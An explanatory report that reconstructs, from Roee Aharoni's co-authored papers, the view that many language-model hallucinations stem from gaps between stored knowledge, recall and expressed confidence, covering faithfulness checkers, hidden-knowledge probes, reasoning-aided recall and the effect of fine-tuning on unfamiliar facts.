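# Roee Aharoni on hallucination as a gap between what a language model knows and what it says

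## What the view is and which papers it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that their source material does not support. Together, a group of papers co-written by Roee Aharoni, whom Google Research lists as a research scientist in Tel Aviv, suggest that many false answers come from two mismatches in models that did learn something relevant. The common explanation, that the model never learned the fact and generated something plausible instead, would then be incomplete.

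One mismatch is between the facts a model stores and the answers it gives. Suppose a model's training text said several times that a minor painter was born in Ghent. When a user asks where the painter was born, the model answers "Antwerp", but when the user asks it to choose between Antwerp and Ghent, it always picks Ghent, whichever name comes first. The model seems to have stored the fact, but it did not give it in answer to the open question.

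The other mismatch is between a model's confidence and how firmly it words its answers. Suppose someone asks a model twenty times when a certain footbridge opened. It answers 1931 seven times, 1934 six times, and other years the rest of the time, but it states every answer flatly, without a "probably." A reader who sees only one reply cannot tell that asking again would most likely produce a different year.

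The remedy for a hallucination depends on its cause. If the model lacks a fact, the remedy is more training data or a search engine. If the model has stored the fact but fails to produce it, the remedy is better recall. If the model is unsure, it could avoid a false statement by hedging or by giving a less specific answer, such as "the early 1930s". These last two mismatches don't explain every hallucination, because a model can also learn a popular falsehood and repeat it consistently and confidently.

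Aharoni does not appear to have set out this view in a talk or post. This report reconstructs it from his joint papers, and each paper's claims belong to all its co-authors. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) perhaps comes closest to a general statement. It conjectures that some factual mistakes arise when fluency or a familiar format takes priority over accuracy. Yona repeats the conjecture in slides for a workshop talk that name Aharoni and Geva, but the words are Yona's.

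### The basic concepts

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. A temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding, and higher values raise the chance of drawing unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding therefore gives only one answer, while repeated sampling can also give alternatives, sometimes including a correct answer that greedy decoding misses.

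Models acquire most of their facts in pre-training, the long first phase in which they learn to predict a very large body of text. Parametric knowledge is the factual information stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It does not include text that a user or a search tool supplies with the question. Closed-book question answering tests only parametric knowledge, because the model gets a factual question and no documents or search. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on chosen examples, which in these studies are question-answer pairs.

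### Two senses of hallucination

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing taxonomy to separate two failures that are both called "hallucination". A faithfulness hallucination contradicts or goes beyond a text the model was given, as when a summary changes a figure in the article. A factuality hallucination contradicts the world, as when a model with no documents names the wrong birthplace. A summary can fail in only one of these ways. If it adds a true fact missing from the article, it is unfaithful but factual, and if it copies an error from the article, it is faithful but not factual.

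Aharoni's papers from 2021 to 2023 deal largely with faithfulness. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built an automatic check for chatbots that are supposed to base their replies on a given passage. It works by asking the same question of two texts:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the chatbot's reply, and a question-writing model produces questions to which those phrases are the answers.
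2. A question-answering model tries each question on the reply itself. If it does not recover the original phrase, the method discards the question.
3. The same model answers the surviving questions from the source passage, or finds no answer there.
4. The method compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise a further model judges whether the passage's answer implies the reply's answer (score 1) or contradicts it (score 0). A question with no answer in the passage also scores 0, and unclear cases get a score for shared words.
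5. The average over all questions is the reply's score.

In one example, the reply calls coffee "very acidic" but the passage says it is slightly acidic. The generated question, "What is very acidic?", has no answer in the passage and scores 0. Three authors labeled replies by hand until they had 300 that were consistent with the passage and 300 that were not. The method classified these replies with 77.3% accuracy, versus 65.3% for a model that compared the whole reply with the whole passage. It makes mistakes on small talk. A reply that called purple "my favorite color" lost points because the passage defined purple differently.

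By then there were many checks of this kind, each tested on its own data. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) converted 11 existing datasets of summaries, dialogues, paraphrases and fact-checking claims to a single yes-or-no label and ran 12 checking methods on them. They define consistency strictly, judging a text only against its source, whether or not the source is right about the world. They argue that this makes the task better defined, since judgments about the world depend on what the judge knows and believes. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best single method, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, averaged 81.5. Q² reached 80.7, and averaging the three best methods gave 86.0. Of 80 examples that all three got wrong, 35 had the wrong human label.

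The strongest of these checkers needed better training data. Earlier efforts had corrupted human-written summaries by rule, for instance by swapping names. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) instead collected mistakes that models had actually made. They had five summarization models of different sizes summarize news articles, then had a much larger model, FLAN-PaLM, label each summary as consistent with its article or not, which produced 1.4 million examples. By FLAN-PaLM's labels, about two thirds of the smallest model's summaries were inconsistent, compared with about one in seven of the largest model's. Adding the examples to an existing checker's training data raised its score on *TRUE*'s summarization sets from 82.7 to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM, which is about fifty times larger than the checker, scored 84.9.

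All three projects compare one text with another. This comparison can show that a statement lacks support, but not where the statement came from, and it requires a source text.

### Separating what a model stores from what it reads

The papers begin to treat stored knowledge as an object in its own right with Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*. A model that answers questions about a passage can draw on the passage or on its own weights, and its answer does not reveal which. Neeman and colleagues trained a model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from parametric knowledge. (They concede in a footnote that "knowledge" may be too human a word for a network that predicts tokens, but keep it as a useful abstraction.)

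The training data came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries paired with passages. The team made new examples from the originals by changing only the passage. One question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. With the original passage, the passage answer and the parametric answer should both be "Ukraine". In an altered copy, "Brazil" replaces "Ukraine" in the passage, so the passage answer should become "Brazil" while the parametric answer stays the same. In two more copies, one with an empty passage and one with an unrelated passage, the passage answer should be "unanswerable".

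On altered passages, a model with ordinary training followed the passage 66.8% of the time. The two-answer model, trained on all the variants, did so 84.9% of the time and lost only about one point on unaltered passages. Its two answers matched on 18.5% of the altered passages. When the team left either the altered passages or the empty and unrelated ones out of training, that figure rose above 92%.

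The separation was far from complete. If the parametric answer came from the weights alone, the passage would not affect it, but its accuracy was 31.1% with an empty passage and 44.7% with an altered one. *DisentQA* suggests that the model may pick up hints from the altered text. A more serious problem is that many of the correct parametric answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers had not, accuracy with an empty passage fell to 7.4%. *DisentQA* therefore shows that a model can learn to keep two kinds of answer apart, but the answer it labels as parametric is a poor measure of what its weights contain.

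The later papers mostly drop the passage and use closed-book questions, where "hallucination" has its factual sense. Gekhman and colleagues narrow the term further, to wrong answers that a model gives after fine-tuning to questions it could answer after pre-training. Work on faithfulness also continued. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, which Aharoni co-wrote, break a generated text into small question-and-answer pairs to find exactly which part the source does not support.

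### EntityQuestions

Several of the closed-book studies use the same question set, EntityQuestions. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) originally created it in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* to test search systems that find passages by learned similarity of meaning. Those systems did badly, especially on questions about rarely mentioned people and places. One of them found a useful passage within its top 20 results for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for an older keyword method.

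Sciavolino and colleagues built the set from Wikidata, a collaborative database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They chose 24 relations, such as place of birth, headquarters and creator, and wrote a question template for each. For example, a triple linking Arve Furset to a birthplace becomes "Where was Arve Furset born?", with the birthplace as the answer. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, and sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation for testing. Every fact has a supporting sentence in Wikipedia.

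The dataset suits the study of parametric knowledge because its answers are short and easy to score, its subjects range from famous to obscure, and models have probably seen many of its facts, since Wikipedia is a standard part of pre-training data. Gekhman and colleagues use it for fine-tuning, and Yona and colleagues add less specific correct answers to it.

Testing what a model knows by sampling its answers repeatedly also has weaknesses. Automatic scoring usually requires an exact match with the reference answer, so it can reject a correct paraphrase or a correct but broader answer. This seems to be a modest problem, since 90 of the 100 non-matching answers that Gekhman and colleagues inspected were wrong. Lucky guessing may be a bigger one. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Aharoni, compared repeated sampling with a crude baseline that tries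 the most common answers in order. For some models the baseline found the right answer more often, and an abstract on Google Research's page for Aharoni lists EntityQuestions among the datasets where guessing does as well or better. A correct answer that appears once in many samples is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

### Who wrote what

Aharoni co-wrote all the papers above except the one that introduced EntityQuestions, but is not the first author of any. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work. The first author is Or Honovich on *Q²* and *TRUE*, Ella Neeman on *DisentQA*, and Zorik Gekhman on *TrueTeacher* and the 2024 fine-tuning study. Gal Yona is the first author of the 2024 paper on answer granularity (how specific an answer is) and its companion on uncertainty, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty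 in Words?* (2024), both written with Aharoni and Mor Geva. Aharoni also co-wrote a 2026 paper on how reasoning affects the recall of stored facts.

*Inside-Out* (2025), *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) develop closely related ideas, but Aharoni is not an author of any of them. They provide some of the most direct evidence for a gap between what a model stores and what it outputs, including work on hidden knowledge, which researchers can read from a model's internal states but not from its output probabilities.

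## Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Researchers need evidence other than the answer itself to distinguish a fact that a model never stored from one that it stored but failed to recall. They have looked for this evidence in models' internal states, in models' ability to complete a familiar passage, and in the answers models give after a long reasoning trace.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, began by defining knowledge in a way that does not depend on a single answer. One answer is a poor guide because it can change with the wording of the question, and because greedy decoding can miss an answer that has a higher overall probability. They instead take many plausible answers to a question and score each one using information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the scores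 rank the right way:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

K depends on what the scores are computed from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens. Internal scores can also use hidden states, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

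The team tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The team added the reference answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another model then labeled the answers, with over 99% accuracy against human labels. Exact matching would have missed at least 60% of the correct answers.

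The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would label the answer correct when prompted to evaluate it. The internal score came from a linear classifier that the team trained to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifier multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

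For every model and every type of question, the classifier gave a higher average K than the best external score. The average relative gap was 40%, as between a K of 0.5 and one of 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer always gave the best external score, and for Llama it came fairly close to the classifier. Some of the gap between what a model knows and what it says can therefore be detected externally, since a model can often recognize an answer that it is unlikely to generate.

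Gemma's scores for one question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", show how the measures can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Score when asked to judge it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
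| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. In 9% of questions, as in this one, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. Counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%.

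Such answers limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

### Whether the classifier reads knowledge or adds its own

These results are evidence of storage only if the classifier gets the facts from the model. It could instead learn them during its own training, or learn a shortcut that has little to do with truth.

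Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the first possibility by keeping the classifier's 2,000 training questions separate from the test questions. For marriages, they also made sure no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear classifier trained this way can't have learned who wrote a particular book in the test, so any information about that book must come from the model's hidden states.

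The team designed the training examples to block two shortcuts. A classifier trained on invented wrong answers might only learn which answers the model finds unlikely, so they used wrong answers the model had generated. The classifier might also learn to spot questions the model can answer, without learning which answer is right, so they gave it a right and a wrong answer to the same question and used only questions the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. K adds a further check because it compares answers to the same question, so a classifier can't score well just by judging how hard the question is. The team did not test whether these shortcuts would have been a problem in practice.

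The classifier could still have learned general patterns, such as what a record label's name tends to look like. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes related work by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who trained predictors on the past answers of many models. Those predictors predicted correctness about as well as classifiers built for a single model. If the same is true of ranking answers, some of the classifier's success comes from general features that make an answer look right. Training it on a different model's hidden states would help show how much, but *Inside-Out* does not report that comparison.

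The test is also weaker than the definition, which requires the internal score to beat every possible external score. The team tried only three, and a better prompt might draw out some of the facts that seem hidden.

### Stored in context, lost in questions

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right context can bring out. Their own test uses only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internal states are not public.

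They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they give it the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear and ask it to continue. In a second version, they add a direct question after the same text. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct. To count as known, it has to pass the same threshold on four separate questions without the text. Two are in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two are in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

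Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

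Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. The article text may also help a model guess, although the team tried to remove guessable facts. *LUMOS* (2026) objects more broadly that studies of outputs and of internal states rarely check what a model saw in training. Wikipedia was very likely in the training data, but that is still an inference.

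A comparison with multiple-choice questions gives stronger evidence. Most models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could pick it from a list. They seem to have stored the link in both directions but to have trouble retrieving it in one.

### How reasoning improves recall

Models can recover many of these facts by reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. Why reasoning helps is less obvious here than in algebra, because a question such as "Who wrote this book?" has no steps to work through.

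Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to explain it in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference between them must come from how the model uses those weights. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, covering the same four relations as *Inside-Out*.

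Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for a question, they sample N answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. A high pass@k at large k shows that the model can produce a correct answer, even if it usually gives a wrong one.

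Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and the advantage often grew with k, up to the maximum of 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. The gains do not seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the more complex ones showed no sign of gaining more, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

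Reasoning may help because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers, largely regardless of what the trace contains. To test this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a single attempt, the model then answered 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, up from 20.6% with no reasoning, and 55.4% of EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching reasoning mode on does not explain the whole gain.

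On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No length of filler matched real reasoning on a summary of pass@k that gave more weight to large k. On single answers, however, filler came close to real reasoning, which scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets. Computation alone may therefore account for most of the improvement that a user who asks once would see.

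The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which the team calls factual priming. They used a language model to list the facts in each reasoning trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning trace. Both versions clearly beat filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full reasoning.

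When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning and named the seventh king with filler. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. In this example, the model seems to be counting along a list more than recalling by association. The filter also allowed facts to mention the answer if they did not tie it to the question. When the team removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still considerably outperformed filler.

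When a model primes itself with its own statements, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared traces within each question. They plotted the success rate after traces with false facts against the success rate after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests that false facts do lower the success rate, but by much less than the pooled figures suggest.

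Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the rates are based on as few as ten traces, and the random error in such small samples can flatten a fitted line by itself. Under the fact-checking instructions, the model also had to mark a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so some "false" facts may be true but obscure. Inserting false facts into clean traces would test cause and effect more directly.

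The team also simulated a system that keeps only the better traces. Keeping only traces that stated any facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3% and 59.8%, respectively. A system that can search the web to check every fact could often just look up the answer, so it may be more practical to reward accurate intermediate facts during training, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest.

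Other groups have also found that reasoning helps recall, though not always. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) report that reasoning raised the open model GPT-OSS-20B's score on trivia questions from 45.2% to 60.1%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 70.0%. The new traces did not look better reasoned, but the right answer often appeared earlier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of only 2.3 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. It attributes the losses largely to models refusing more questions when they reason. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) found that more recent frontier models generally recalled memorized chemical measurements better the more they reasoned, for reasons not yet established.

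### Recall or lucky guessing

Pass@k gives credit for any correct answer among many attempts, so lucky guesses can raise the score. Yona and colleagues measured this effect in *Keep Guessing?* using lists of common answers, one for each type of question, drawn from EntityQuestions' training data. Each list is the same regardless of whom or what a question is about. Even so, on 128 questions from all 24 relations, the first k answers on the list beat k sampled answers from each of the four models tested, once k was large enough. In mathematics, they examined ten correct answers from a weaker model and found faulty reasoning behind nine.

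The list does well when there are few possible answers. The training data contain only 52 different answers to questions about a player's position, but 9,608 to questions about someone's child. *Thinking to Recall* uses four relations with many possible answers, which should make guessing much harder. Yona and colleagues give separate results for only one of the four, marriage, where sampling beat the list. Even so, a few samples followed by the list usually did better than sampling alone. The other three relations are authors, manufacturers and record labels. A few large companies may account for many of the answers about manufacturers and record labels.

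The choice of questions therefore reduces the problem without removing it. Two other findings give fairly good support to the claim that reasoning improves recall. Reasoning improved accuracy when models gave only one answer, which extra attempts cannot explain. It could still have raised pass@k by making the guesses more varied, but Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning became more consistently correct when they used it. Testing the list of common answers on all four relations would show how often a single right answer in 100 tries is luck.

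Recall can also depend on the language of the question. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, including Aharoni, tested four models on the same facts in 13 languages (*Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, 2025). On average, the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13. The 42.5% figure probably overstates what the models have stored, because they had 13 chances to guess each fact.

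## How fine-tuning on new facts affects the use of old ones

Developers usually fine-tune a model before they release it, and their examples may contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. Several researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up. For example, training a model to name the right county for a village it has no information about may teach it to give a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact. Gekhman and colleagues credit this conjecture to Leo Gao (2021) and to John Schulman, Yoav Goldberg, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, and Lei Huang and colleagues (all 2023). In 2024, they tested whether learning new facts through fine-tuning makes a model worse at answering questions it could answer before.

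### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The test required a way to tell which facts were new to the model. The team used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model fresh from pre-training, and sorted question-answer pairs from EntityQuestions with a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question:

1. They built ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen question-answer pairs of the same kind. These pairs show the model the format, but the choice of pairs can also change its answer.
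2. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers.
3. They marked an answer correct if it exactly matched the reference answer.
4. They assigned the fact to one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | Correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answers are always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
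| MaybeKnown | Greedy answers are sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director, actor, journalist |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, Texas |

About a third of the facts were Unknown. The team built training sets of 6,142 pairs with different shares of Unknown facts and trained a copy of the model on each for 50 epochs (passes through the data). By then, the model answered every training question correctly. The training and test questions covered different facts, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

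### What happened to the old facts

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Ending training at this peak is called early stopping.

To test whether the Unknown examples were harmful or neutral, the team removed them and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. But after 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on Known examples alone did little damage.

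In another experiment, each training set contained only one category. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
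| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts, the model missed 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with all ten prompts. MaybeKnown facts, which the model produces only some of the time, were the best training examples. With early stopping, training on them raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's recall of such facts.

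The team also fitted a linear regression to the results after each epoch:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is Known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that is Unknown and fitted)

An example is "fitted" once the model answers it correctly. Suppose half of a training set is Unknown. If fitted Unknown examples grow from 5% to 50% of the set while the share of fitted Known examples stays the same, predicted accuracy falls by 8.3 × 0.45, or about 3.7 points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of its data points come from different epochs of the same training run, so it may predict new runs less well.

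The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded a company or wrote a book, though it was smaller there, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture. In their view, a model that learns the locations of unfamiliar places also learns more generally to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support.

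### Three remedies

Early stopping is the easiest remedy and prevented most of the harm in these experiments. It may work less well when developers train a model on many tasks at once, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

Filtering out the Unknown examples protects the model even during long training, with no loss of accuracy. However, sorting the full dataset took more than 15 million model runs. Filtering also removes examples that could be used to train a model to answer "I don't know".

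The third remedy keeps the Unknown examples but replaces their answers with "I don't know". On a training set that was half Unknown, with early stopping, this raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions (0.618 × 0.587), while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. With longer training, the model answered slightly fewer questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8%.

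### What the 2024 study could not settle

The study used one model and short answers, and measured hallucination indirectly, through test accuracy. The reasoning is that the model will answer incorrectly about facts it never learned, whatever the fine-tuning, so a drop in accuracy must come from facts it could produce before. This is reasonable, but test accuracy does not distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but fails to recall.

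The Unknown label has a similar problem. It means only that the right answer never appeared in 170 attempts, and models can store answers that they never generate. But accuracy on Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2% after fine-tuning, so the model was close to recalling only a few of these facts. It may still have stored the others, since a fact that is very hard to retrieve would also stay unanswered.

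*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that models can learn to answer questions about a few Unknown facts without being trained on them. The team applied SliCK to two other models and fine-tuned them only on MaybeKnown facts. Afterwards, 3.4% of Qwen2-7B's Unknown facts and 8.3% of LLaMA3-8B's had become MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. Some of this is noise, because about 5% of the facts in the two lowest categories also moved up when the team retested an unchanged model. But none of those reached HighlyKnown, while 527 of Qwen's Unknown facts did after training. Li and colleagues suggest that the models inferred these facts from related ones, but better recall would explain the result equally well.

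### Later tests of the explanation

Later studies confirm the effect on other models, including larger ones. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on EntityQuestions. After one pass through 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly answered 72.1% of the questions it knew best, compared with 89.8% when it trained on its best-known facts instead. Training on moderately familiar facts again gave the best overall result.

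The explanation has held up less well. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on three Qwen and Llama models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which Aharoni did not co-write. They then compared the conjecture with two other explanations. One is limited capacity, in which new facts displace old ones because the model is running out of room. The other is interference, in which learning a fact disturbs stored facts with similar internal representations.

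In one experiment, a model was taught the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

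Both sets contained equally many facts that the model did not know, so neither limited capacity nor a general habit of unsupported answering easily explains this difference. The harm also increased gradually with similarity to real cities. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of hybrid name, and 10.3 points for realistic names. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the four kinds already ranked in the same order by similarity to its representations of real cities.

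Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, its "key", and each answer has a vector u. Learning a new fact with subject j and answer a changes the score of any answer y to an old question about subject h by approximately

change in score = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. An identifier's key overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning its country has little effect on Milan. The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Each new fact adds a small disturbance, and the total grows roughly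 with the square root of the number of facts, so a hundred times as many facts with the same average overlap would cause about ten times the disturbance.

A different kind of experiment also points to interference. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a fanciful text that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model also called polluted water vermilion. A text's key word often appeared in unrelated contexts like this when the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and three exposures to the text could be enough to cause the effect. A general habit of guessing would not explain why the word from the training text kept appearing.

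These results don't rule out the conjecture. A habit of guessing could spread mainly to names that resemble the training examples, and Kaplan and colleagues' invented facts covered only one kind of question. Interference between similar names also doesn't obviously explain why learning where places are would harm answers about founders.

Shared wording may be part of the reason. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, taught a model about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about the others. They tested it on reworded questions about people it already knew. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. In the 2024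 study, all the fine-tuning questions followed the same instruction, which could have helped the harm spread.

Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts only partly predicts the harm. A small number of new facts did much more damage if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same kind, such as other people's birth years. The 2024 regression does not account for this.

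Interference is the better-supported explanation for harm to similar facts, but the conjecture may still explain some of the harm to other kinds of question.

### Whether the old facts are still there

The follow-up studies differ on which part of the network is responsible. Attention layers let a model draw on earlier words in the text, while feed-forward layers are thought to hold many of its facts. Dang and colleagues found that after models learned new facts, their attention to the person's name and their accuracy fell together. When the researchers limited changes to the attention layers, accuracy improved. On EntityQuestions, however, attention to the name fell even further as accuracy improved, so weaker attention to names can't be the whole cause.

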